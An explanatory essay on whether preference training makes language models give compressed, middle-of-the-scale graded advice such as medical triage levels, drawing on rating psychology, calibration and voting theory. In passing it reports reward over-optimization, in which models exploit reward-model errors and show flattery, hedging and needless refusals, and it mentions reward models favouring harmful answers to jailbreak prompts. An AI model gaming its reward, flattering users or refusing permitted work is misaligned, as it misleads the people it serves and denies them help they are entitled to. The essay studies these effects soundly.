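# Does preference training pull model recommendations toward the moderate middle?

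## Graded advice, preference training and the question

A graded judgment is an answer that places a case on an ordered scale. People often ask language models for such judgments, such as how urgent a symptom is, how many marks an essay deserves, or how likely an event is. In several recent tests, the models rated the lowest cases too high and the highest cases too low. Some researchers suspect that the cause is preference training, the stage of development in which a model learns to produce answers that people like.

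A pull toward the middle would matter in medical triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used a four-level scale to test the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

| Level | Urgency | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not urgent | Stay at home and keep watch |
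| B | Somewhat urgent | Book an appointment in the coming weeks |
| C | Urgent | Be seen in the next 24–48 hours |
| D | Emergency | Leave for the emergency department now |

This scale is ordinal, meaning its levels have an order, but the step from A to B need not be the same size as the step from C to D.

Suppose a model avoids A and D. A patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, belongs at D, but the model recommends C and the patient spends the night at home. A patient with a mild viral sore throat belongs at A, but the model recommends B and the patient takes up an unnecessary appointment. Clinicians call the first error under-triage (advice less urgent than the reference standard) and the second over-triage.

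Under-triage is the more serious error because it can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note, while over-triage mostly adds to the use of health services. That added use still adds up when many people consult AI before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice given to patients, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI called this a major reason for using it. ChatGPT Health did best at the two middle levels and much worse at A and D, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as central tendency bias, a rater's habit of avoiding extreme categories.

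### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built through further training, answers in two sentences.

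Developers call everything between those two states post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard early method, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Training starts with imitation. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model responds to a question by answering it, whereas a base model may continue with more questions.

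Next, the contractors ranked, but did not score, several model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking records which answers a person preferred, but not by how much or why.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much raters would like an answer. It gives each answer a single score, and a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices people make. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ as

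$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$, short for $r(x,y_1)$, is the score of the first answer and $r_2$ is the score of the second. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores it is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding five points to every answer changes nothing.

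The developers fit the scores by minimising a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by one point and about 1.31 if it trails by one point. When it trails, training pushes the two scores towards the order that matches the rater's choice.

The formula has no term for truth or urgency, so the reward model learns to score higher whichever advice raters prefer, whether or not it is correct. If raters judging a real emergency prefer "see a doctor tomorrow" to "go to the emergency department now", the model learns to score the worse advice higher.

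In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT went through this with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

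The first term is the average score of the answers that the model $\pi$ gives. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from the imitation stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows quickly when the new model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

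The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained too hard to maximize its score learns to exploit its errors. Lambert lists hedging among the signs of this over-optimization in early chat models, along with stock phrases, flattery and needless refusals. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could still give long, hedging answers to simple questions.

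Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Preference training includes both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

RLHF once dominated post-training, but Lambert now calls it "just one piece". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it beside two other sources of reward. One is a checkable outcome, such as a correct mathematics answer or working code. The other is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to score an answer. AI graders have also taken over much of the work of comparing answers. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early example, a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI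 judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data have a lot of noise and little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. If that is right, an AI grader that favors moderate answers would pass that preference on very consistently to the model being trained.

So blaming "RLHF" for a 2026 model's behaviour is rather imprecise. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose training is well documented, mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models. Some newer training methods train ten or so specialist models and then combine their skills in a single model.

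### Four patterns that look alike

People describe quite different behaviours as playing safe or sitting on the fence. The tables below use invented answers to distinguish four of them.

**Compression** means ratings that are too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top.

| True level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended level | B | B | C | C |

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this compression when models scored patients' drawings of clocks from 0 to 5. The models tended to score true 0s as 1s and true 5s as 4s. The term "compression" refers to the pattern of answers, whatever the cause. Central tendency bias is compression that comes from avoiding extreme categories rather than from not knowing enough about the case.

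**One-way caution** means errors that run mostly towards the more urgent category, whatever the true level.

| True level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended level | B | C | D | D |

At level A, caution looks the same as compression because both send patients to a doctor unnecessarily, but the two differ in emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports under-triage in only 23 of 415 emergency trials, although accuracy averaged over all four levels ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% depending on the chatbot. Most of the errors must therefore be below the emergency level, which is hard to reconcile with a pull to the middle. The study also measured directed error separately at each level, counting over-triage as positive and under-triage as negative. Compression and caution both give a positive figure at A, but at D compression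 gives a negative figure and caution gives one near zero.

**Verbal hedging** is a matter of wording. The advice can be full of doubt while the level is right every time.

| True level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended level | A | B | C | D |
| Wording | "Most likely fine at home" | "Perhaps book a routine visit" | "I would lean towards being seen tomorrow" | "It may be wise to go to the emergency department" |

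Hedging can do harm of its own, because a frightened patient may well act differently on "it may be wise to go" than on "go now". But evidence that preference training produces hedged prose does not show that it changes which level of advice a model gives.

**Sharpening** makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, wherever that answer falls on the scale. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it as any process that shifts a base model towards the responses it is more certain of. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes one simple version, which raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. The table applies this method, with a power of two, to two emergencies.

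| True level | Stage | Recommends A | Recommends B | Recommends C | Recommends D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, textbook stroke | Before | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| D, textbook stroke | After | 0% | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| D, worsening asthma | Before | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D, worsening asthma | After | 0% | 2% | 78% | 20% |

Sharpening moves answers about the stroke to the correct end of the scale but moves answers about the asthma attack away from it, although the procedure is the same and does not favor the middle. A model that leaned toward the middle before training can therefore look more compressed afterward.

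Preference training can sharpen a model's output, concentrating it on fewer answers. Xiao and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that maximises reward with no drift penalty will give the majority's answer every time. Reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code also sharpens. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it raises success on a single try but often shrinks the range of problems that a model can solve over many tries.

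### The causal question

Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that RLHF may give a model the same aversion to extreme ratings that human annotators have. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that forecasts events, calls RLHF the likely source of its models' tendency to hedge towards a probability of 0.5. However, Zhang and colleagues tested finished commercial models, so their experiment can show that compression exists but not which stage of training caused it.

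For that one needs a before and an after. Compared with the same model before preference training, do its graded answers move inward at both ends? Number the triage levels 1 to 4, and let $m(k)$ be the average level that a model recommends for cases whose true level is $k$. Preference training pulls towards the middle if

$$m_{\text{after}}(1) > m_{\text{before}}(1) \quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{after}}(4) < m_{\text{before}}(4)$$

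Both conditions matter. If the average rises at level 1 and holds or rises at level 4, training has made the model more cautious. If neither average moves and only the phrasing changes, the effect is verbal hedging. Sharpening is harder to detect, because it can satisfy both conditions when the earlier model's most likely answers were already too close to the middle. Detecting it requires comparing the full distribution of answers to each case before and after training.

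The best choice for "the same model before" is the version that developers saved after imitation training and just before preference training. A raw base model lacks the imitation training too, and often lacks training on rubrics and checkable outcomes that the finished assistant received, so a gap between the two can't be attributed to preference training alone. The base model may also struggle to answer in the required format.

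Three other explanations could produce compressed ratings with no help from preference training.

- Limited information: a rater who can't tell how severe a case is will often do best with a guess near the middle, and at A and D every error points inward anyway, because there is no level further out.
- Training data with few extreme cases: Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest this for ChatGPT Health, a referee in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) thought it likely, and Zhang and colleagues allow that it may contribute to the errors on clock drawings.
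- The answer format: the ChatGPT Health test required a single letter, so a model had no way to recommend home care now and the emergency department if breathing gets worse, and a middle letter may have been the nearest fit.

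## Central tendency in human raters, and what uncertainty alone produces

Psychologists found a pull toward the middle in people long before anyone looked for one in language models. In early experiments on the sense of time, people overestimated short intervals and underestimated long ones. They judged intervals at an "indifference point" in between about right. Some investigators thought this point was a fixed property of the body and tried to match it to the pulse, the breath or the swing of a leg.

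*Vierordt's Law for Space and Time* (Wearden, 2024) describes a 1909 monograph in which the American psychologist Harry Hollingworth asked people to reproduce lengths. The length they reproduced most accurately changed with the range of lengths they had been given. Hollingworth's 1910 follow-up paper, which he reprinted in *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), used squares instead. Students at Barnard College looked at a grey square for five seconds, waited five more, and picked its match from 30 squares on a wall.

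In one experiment, the squares came in sets of five, and each new set dropped the smallest square and added a larger one. An 11 cm square was therefore the largest in one set and the smallest in a later one. Ten observers overestimated it by an average of 0.31 cm when it was the largest and 1.31 cm when it was the smallest. Both errors are positive because people generally overestimate the size of squares. To allow for this, Hollingworth used each square's error when it was in the middle of its set as a baseline. Relative to that baseline, observers underestimated a square when it was among the larger ones in its set and overestimated it when it was among the smaller ones, with four exceptions.

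People shift each judgment toward the middle of the series they have been seeing, which Hollingworth called the law of central tendency. Later experimenters found much the same effect for other senses, according to *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*.

### Central tendency as a rating error

Psychologists who study job appraisals and exam marks use "central tendency" differently, to mean a fault in how someone uses a rating scale. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the idea to Kingsbury, who in 1922 listed fear of making distinctions as one of raters' failings. They describe Guilford's 1954 textbook *Psychometric Methods* as the most systematic attempt to define and quantify such errors. In 1977, DeCotiis defined central tendency as an unwillingness to risk an extreme rating in either direction.

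Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published from 1975 through 1977 and found that the measurements often did not capture the intended concept. The most common measure was the standard deviation of a rater's scores. But if a nurse rates every patient C or D, the scores have a small standard deviation even though the nurse is not reluctant to use D. They therefore proposed the term "restriction of range" for ratings that bunch anywhere on the scale, and kept "central tendency" for ratings that bunch at its midpoint.

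Only one of the four measures in use involved the midpoint, by testing whether the average rating was close to it. That measure isn't enough on its own either, since a rater who gives half the patients A and the other half D also averages in the middle. And ratings clustered narrowly around the midpoint may be correct, if the patients really are all moderately ill.

### Severity and centrality in the Rasch model

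Many-facet Rasch measurement deals with part of this problem by estimating the raters and the cases together. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, use it to look for five effects: severity, central tendency, randomness, halo (a general impression that colours every separate mark) and severity that varies with who or what is being rated. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, write the basic model as

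$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that examinee $n$ gets mark $k$, rather than the mark just below it, from rater $j$ on task $i$. The odds rise with the examinee's ability $\theta_n$ and fall with the task's difficulty $\beta_i$, the rater's severity $\alpha_j$ and the threshold $\tau_k$, which measures how hard it is to move up to mark $k$ from the one below. When the right side is zero, the two marks are equally likely.

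Severity lowers the odds of every step by the same factor. A central rater instead marks weak work too generously and strong work too harshly. To capture this, Jin and Eckes use an extended model in which each rater has a weight $\omega_j$ that multiplies the thresholds, so the last term becomes $\omega_j \tau_k$. A weight above 1 pushes the thresholds apart, so only unusually bad work gets the lowest mark, only unusually good work gets the highest, and everything else gets a middle mark. A weight below 1 describes a rater who overuses the extreme marks.

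In an invented example, the scale has four marks with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the task has difficulty 0, and there are two essays, a weak one with $\theta = -2$ and a strong one with $\theta = 2$.

| Rater | Severity $\alpha$ | Weight $\omega$ | Average mark, weak essay | Average mark, strong essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1.46 | 3.54 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 3.09 |
| Central | 0 | 2 | 1.85 | 3.15 |

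The severe and the central rater treat the strong essay almost alike. Only the weak essay shows the difference between them.

Researchers can also look for central raters without the extra weight, by fitting the basic model and studying its residuals. A residual is the mark a rater gave minus the mark the model predicted. A central rater's residuals tend to be negative where the predicted marks are high and positive where the predicted marks are low, so residuals and predicted marks correlate negatively. An older method used "infit", a statistic for how far a rater's marks stray from the predictions, on the theory that a central rater's marks are too predictable.

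In simulations by Jin and Eckes, the residual correlation and the spread of the thresholds identified central raters well, while infit gave inconsistent results. To explain why, they repeat the example of a rater who gives the same middle mark on ten traits of very different difficulty. This rater is as central as possible but fits the model badly, because the model predicts that the marks will vary.

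The method estimates the quality of the work from the same panel's ratings, so it can identify raters who are more central than their colleagues but not a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale that the whole panel shares. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the statistical model separately to human raters and to language models, with one set of thresholds for each group. A habit that all the language models shared would end up in their common thresholds, and no single model would look unusual.

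Some researchers apply Rasch models to human labels before using them in an AI system. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) does so for ratings of online comments used in deep learning. It argues that raters of different severity should disagree about the same comment, and that each rater's consistency matters more. Agreement doesn't rule out bias, because several raters can share one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) also use many-facet Rasch measurement to correct human labels in AI pipelines. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, calls their work the mirror image of an audit that treats the language models as the raters.

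Such corrections matter most when the labels are scores. The contractors who trained InstructGPT ranked answers, and in a ranking a contractor's severity cancels out because it applies equally to every answer. A central rater would also score two answers closer together than other raters would, but rank them in the same order. This is a problem for the idea that RLHF may pass on annotators' aversion to extreme ratings, because a ranking does not transmit that aversion by itself. The annotators would also have to prefer answers that give moderate advice, which needs separate evidence.

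### Why a good judge leans toward the average

The Rasch weight describes how a rater uses the scale, but not why. A rater who can't see much difference between two essays, and sensibly keeps both marks near the average, may look just like one who sees the difference and won't commit to it.

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea argued in 2000 that the pull Hollingworth found is the sensible kind. In their category adjustment model, a person combines an inexact memory of a thing with knowledge of the category it belongs to. *Children use categories to maximize accuracy in estimation* (Duffy, Huttenlocher and Crawford, 2006) illustrates the two extremes with estimates of height. If you have just measured your height with a ruler, you report the measurement, but if all you know about a stranger is that she is a woman, your best guess is the average height for women.

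Most judgments fall between those limits and call for a blend. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* gives the ideal weight on the average as

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_P^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_L^2}$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the spread that the judge expects among the cases and $\sigma_L$ is the error in observing a single case. If the two are equal, the best estimate lies halfway between the observation and the average. As observation gets more exact, the weight on the average shrinks toward zero. Blending does introduce a bias, but it cuts the random error by more than enough to make up for it, so the mean squared error falls.

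Duffy and colleagues tested the idea on 100 children aged about five and seven. The children saw a cartoon fish for two seconds and, two seconds after it disappeared, adjusted another fish to match its fatness. Both age groups made thin fish too fat and fat fish too thin. When all the sizes were equally common, an extra 100 pixels of true fatness added about 74 pixels to the five-year-olds' answers and 83 pixels to the seven-year-olds'. The model predicts this difference if younger children remember the fish less exactly. Consistent with this, Olkkonen and colleagues, cited in *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size*, found that the pull toward the middle grew when people had to wait longer before answering.

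Researchers dispute whether people make this calculation. *On the Category Adjustment Model*, a re-examination of the 2000 paper, found no evidence that participants had learned the distribution of sizes and used it. A rival explanation is recency, a drift toward whatever people saw last. In the fish experiment, the running average of all earlier fish had an effect, but the previous fish had no detectable effect. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for to consistently capture Bayesian cue* still describes the debate as ongoing. Whatever people actually do, leaning toward the average reduces squared error for any judge with imperfect information, including a language model.

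### A calibrated judge can look compressed

Suppose the levels 1 to 4 are equally common, so that the average case is 2.5. At every level, a judge recognises 60% of cases perfectly and has no idea about the other 40%. For the unknown cases the judge answers 2.5, which is the best available guess. The average rating for a true 4 is then

$$0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 3.4$$

and for a true 1 it is 1.6. True 2s average 2.2 and true 3s average 2.8. Rounded to whole levels, the four averages are 2, 2, 3 and 3, or B, B, C and C, the very pattern that defines compression. Yet this judge has no reluctance about extremes and answers 4 whenever a 4 is recognisable.

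The general result needs only the idea of calibration. A judge is calibrated if, among all the cases that get a certain rating, the average true level equals that rating. Write $T$ for the true level and $R$ for the rating. Two slopes connect them:

$$\text{response slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \qquad \text{calibration slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The response slope is how much the average rating rises when the true level rises by one. To find it, a researcher sorts the cases by true level. The calibration slope is how much the average true level rises when the rating rises by one. To find that, the researcher sorts the cases by rating.

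For a calibrated judge, the leftover error $T - R$ is uncorrelated with the rating, so $\mathrm{Cov}(T,R) = \mathrm{Var}(R)$. The calibration slope is therefore exactly 1. The response slope becomes $\mathrm{Var}(R)/\mathrm{Var}(T)$, which is the share of the variance in true levels that the ratings explain. A judge who explains 60% of the variance has a response slope of 0.6, and if the averages fall on a straight line, the average rating at true level $k$ is

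$$2.5 + 0.6\,(k - 2.5)$$

This again gives 3.4 and 1.6, so the result is the same whether the judge sees some cases clearly and others not at all, or sees every case slightly blurred.

The judge could remove the compression by stretching the ratings away from 2.5 until the response slope reached 1. The ratings would then look fairer to the extreme cases, but if the levels are equally common, the mean squared error would rise from 0.50 to 0.83.

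The next table compares this judge with three others. The variance ratio in the last column is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the standard deviation of the true levels.

| Judge | Response slope | Calibration slope | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and calibrated | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fully informed, but shrinks every rating toward 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Uncertain, and shrinks more than the uncertainty warrants | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.46 |
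| Uncertain, and doesn't shrink at all | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.29 |

The top two judges have the same response slope, but one is doing the best that the evidence allows, while the other knows the right answer and moves away from it. Readers can tell them apart by the calibration slope, but not from a study that reports only average ratings at each true level. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between ratings and true levels, so the correlation and one slope are enough to calculate the other slope.

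Papers use the name "calibration slope" for both quantities. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, include a "calibration-slope analysis" in their protocol for auditing compressed scores, and readers can't tell from the name alone which way the regression runs. A slope of 0.6 means that the ratings are compressed if the cases were sorted by true level, but too extreme if they were sorted by rating.

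This argument assumes a judge who wants to minimise squared error. A judge who only wants to be exactly right will pick the likeliest level, which may well be at an end of the scale. And if missing an emergency is far worse than an unnecessary visit, a good judge who is unsure will choose a more urgent level, so uncertainty shifts ratings toward caution instead of compressing them toward the middle.

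### Errors at the ends can only run inward

A rater's scores will look somewhat compressed on a bounded scale even if the rater has no bias toward the average. For example, a rater on a four-level scale might read 20% of cases one level too high and 20% one level too low. At levels 2 and 3, the errors cancel. At level 4, the rater can't go higher, so the high readings stay at 4 while the low ones become 3, and the average drops to 3.8. At level 1, the average rises to 1.2 for the same reason. The response slope is therefore 0.88 instead of 1.

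*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) builds this edge effect into simulated essay marks by adding random error to each true score, rounding, and cutting off anything below 0 or above 10.

So the direction of errors at an end category is almost worthless as evidence, but their number is more useful. In the example, the rater gets 80% of cases right at levels 1 and 4 but 60% at levels 2 and 3, because half of the misreadings at the ends still produce the correct rating. This edge effect makes the extreme levels easier. ChatGPT Health did worst at those levels, so something else must have contributed, whether uncertainty, a habit of avoiding extremes or the cases themselves.

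### Telling bias from uncertainty

The most direct check is to group cases by the rating the model gave them. If the model is calibrated, the true levels of the cases it rated C average C. If that average is shifted toward D, and the average for cases rated B is shifted toward A, the ratings are closer to the middle than the model's limited information justifies.

A calibration slope above 1 can arise without bias, however, if the test contains more extreme cases than the population the model was calibrated for. Suppose a model is calibrated for a clinic where the true levels have a variance of 0.5, and its readings have an error variance of one third. Its response slope is 0.6 and its calibration slope is 1. Testing it on equal numbers of cases at all four levels raises the variance of the true levels to 1.25 and the calibration slope to about 1.32, although the model has not changed. Zhang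 and colleagues used a balanced set of this kind, with 100 clock drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and 97 at 0. A balanced set helps provide enough extreme cases, but it makes an ordinary lean toward the average harder to distinguish from a bias.

Errors in the reference scores can make an accurate model appear to favor the middle. Uto treats a human score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in human scores that comes from true scores. If reliability is 0.8, even a model that gives every essay its true score will have a response slope of 0.8 when researchers sort essays by human score. Some essays are in the top group only because a human overrated them, so the model's correct marks for those essays look too low.

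Sunkavalli's remedy uses two human raters for each essay. It groups essays by one rater's score and compares the model's score with the other rater's, whose errors are independent of the grouping. The slope between the two human raters serves as a placebo. Compression remained on two of four essay sets after this check. But the check removes only the error in the human scores, not the model's own uncertainty, so the remaining compression could still be what a calibrated judge would produce.

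Changing how much information a case contains tests the cause more directly. A lean that comes from uncertainty should fade as cases become clearer. If a model correctly describes a textbook emergency but still recommends C, uncertainty about the patient is a weak explanation. Asking the model for a probability for each level also helps. If it puts 80% on D and 20% on C, its average is 3.8 (with C as 3 and D as 4), which is closer to D, so uncertainty doesn't explain an answer of C.

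Researchers can also move the average, as Hollingworth did with the squares. If a model learns that most patients at a clinic are emergencies, the ratings it is unsure of should move toward D. A rater that always favors the middle of the scale would stay near B and C. In a balanced test, the average case is at the midpoint, so the two explanations predict the same ratings.

Comparing ratings before and after preference training needs the same care. Training that only made a model worse at distinguishing cases would raise its average rating at level 1 and lower it at level 4, which would satisfy both conditions for a pull toward the middle. Before attributing the shift to an acquired dislike of extremes, one would also want to see the calibration slope rise on the same cases, or the ratings move toward the middle on cases the model could still identify with confidence.

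## How training on comparisons could favour middle answers

Rankings don't record a rater's dislike of extreme scores, so preference training can produce middle ratings only if middle advice wins comparisons or the training strengthens the model's existing lean toward the middle. Either can happen even if no rater likes moderation for its own sake.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose raters read the same description of abdominal pain. On the four-level triage scale, 40% consider it an emergency (D), 25% urgent (C) and 35% routine (B). Each rater prefers the advice closer to their own view, and those equally close to two answers split evenly between them.

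| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency | 60% | 40% |
| Urgent or routine | 65% | 35% |
| Emergency or routine | 52.5% | 47.5% |

"Urgent" wins both of its comparisons, although it has the fewest supporters of the three.

A reward model has to turn these votes into one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Here C averages 62.5%, D 46.25% and B 41.25%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF with no drift penalty always picks the Borda winner. Every patient with this description would then hear "urgent". In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of voting theory in machine learning, An and Du (2026) infer that the statistics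 of training can make a model feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety tuning.

Simple majority voting would also choose C in this example, so the Borda count is not really the cause. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if voters' opinions lie along a line, and each voter prefers options closer to their own, the median voter's favourite beats every other option head to head. On a line from routine to emergency, the median rater here says "urgent", and one could fairly call that what the group wants.

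The median and the Borda count can pick different levels near the ends of the scale. Suppose 55% of raters say D and 45% say C, and they compare all four levels. The median rater says D, and D beats C head to head, but C has the higher Borda count, by 82% to 78%. This is because every rater prefers C to B, whereas the raters who said C are split between B and D, which are equally far from their own view. D needs more than 60% support to win the Borda count, and so does A when raters are split between A and B. The fit can therefore favour the level nearer the middle even when a majority prefers the end level, but only when the split is close.

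The pull toward the middle also depends on which errors raters consider worse. If raters who say C would rather send a patient somewhere too urgent than not urgent enough, they prefer D to B. D then wins with any majority, while A needs 67% instead of 60%, so the pull is toward more urgent care rather than toward the middle.

The result also depends on the pool of answers, because the proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If the model only writes C and D answers for this patient, the 55% majority is enough for D to win. If the pool contains two differently worded B answers, D needs 67% to win. An and Du list this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the Borda count's known faults.

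The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, not closeness to the middle of a scale. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five people, but red wins by seven pairwise votes to six because nobody puts it last. On an ordered scale, the broadly acceptable answer tends to lie between the opinions that raters hold, although if nearly all of them say D, the answer is D.

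Sometimes the middle answer is the least acceptable one. A rater might think that a patient with chest pain needs either an ambulance or nothing, because an appointment in two days would be too late in an emergency and unnecessary otherwise. If the 35% who said "routine" in the first example ranked D above C for this reason, D would beat C by 75% to 25% and rank first overall.

### Strong opinions and mild ones

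Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and mildly prefer not to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. The chatbot learns to follow the majority and leave the grants out, although telling everyone about them would do more good on average.

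In triage, a minority of raters, say 30%, might recognise an unusual heart attack and think that waiting until tomorrow could kill the patient. Their votes count no more than those of the 70% who think going to the emergency department is slightly excessive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters value an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options from 0.8 up, half the raters value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average value of every option is therefore its own number, which makes 1 the best option. The fitted scores instead followed the Borda count, which ranks an option just below 0.8 highest. Options from 0.8 up are worth more on average, but half the raters prefer almost any option below 0.8 to them.

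Random rater error alone doesn't have this effect. If raters' errors follow the same distribution for every answer, the paper proves under mild conditions that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value. The effect therefore requires systematic disagreement, where some raters consistently want one thing and others want another.

Real preference data do mix such groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Pooling the labels produced a compromise, but between two goals rather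 than two levels of urgency.

Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects with trained labellers. But the voting analogy has weak points. An and Du relay the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write endless variations and changes as developers collect more data. The Borda proof also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It finds that a rule for choosing such a model based only on majority preferences must sometimes go against a preference that every rater shares.

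*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict the Borda proof, namely that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's vote. A reward model also learns from many similar patients, so it probably pools different people's votes anyway.

When developers replace a crowd of human raters with one AI grader, they remove much of the disagreement between raters. Pooled human opinion is therefore a weaker explanation for middle answers from a recent model trained mostly on AI feedback than it was for those from InstructGPT.

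### How the drift penalty preserves a lean

The reward model only ranks the answers. How often the language model gives each one depends on the drift penalty as well. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Xiao and colleagues use in the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same solution. If all answers have the same reward, their probabilities don't change.

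A model might recommend C to 80% of patients with a certain description and D to 20%, while 60% of raters prefer D. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of D by 1.5, which raises its share only to 27%, so the model still recommends C to most patients. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it occurs even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With $\beta = 0.1$, D's share rises to 94%, and the raters who preferred C have almost no influence.

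Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse". They trace it to starting models that give nearly all of the probability to one of two answers. In their experiments with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting probabilities for pairs of sampled answers were often this lopsided, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. But length can't explain a collapse in a triage test where the answer is a single letter.

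*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty opposes it. The formula is consistent with both accounts, because a large $\beta$ preserves the starting model's lean and a small $\beta$ exaggerates the lead of the highest-scoring answer.

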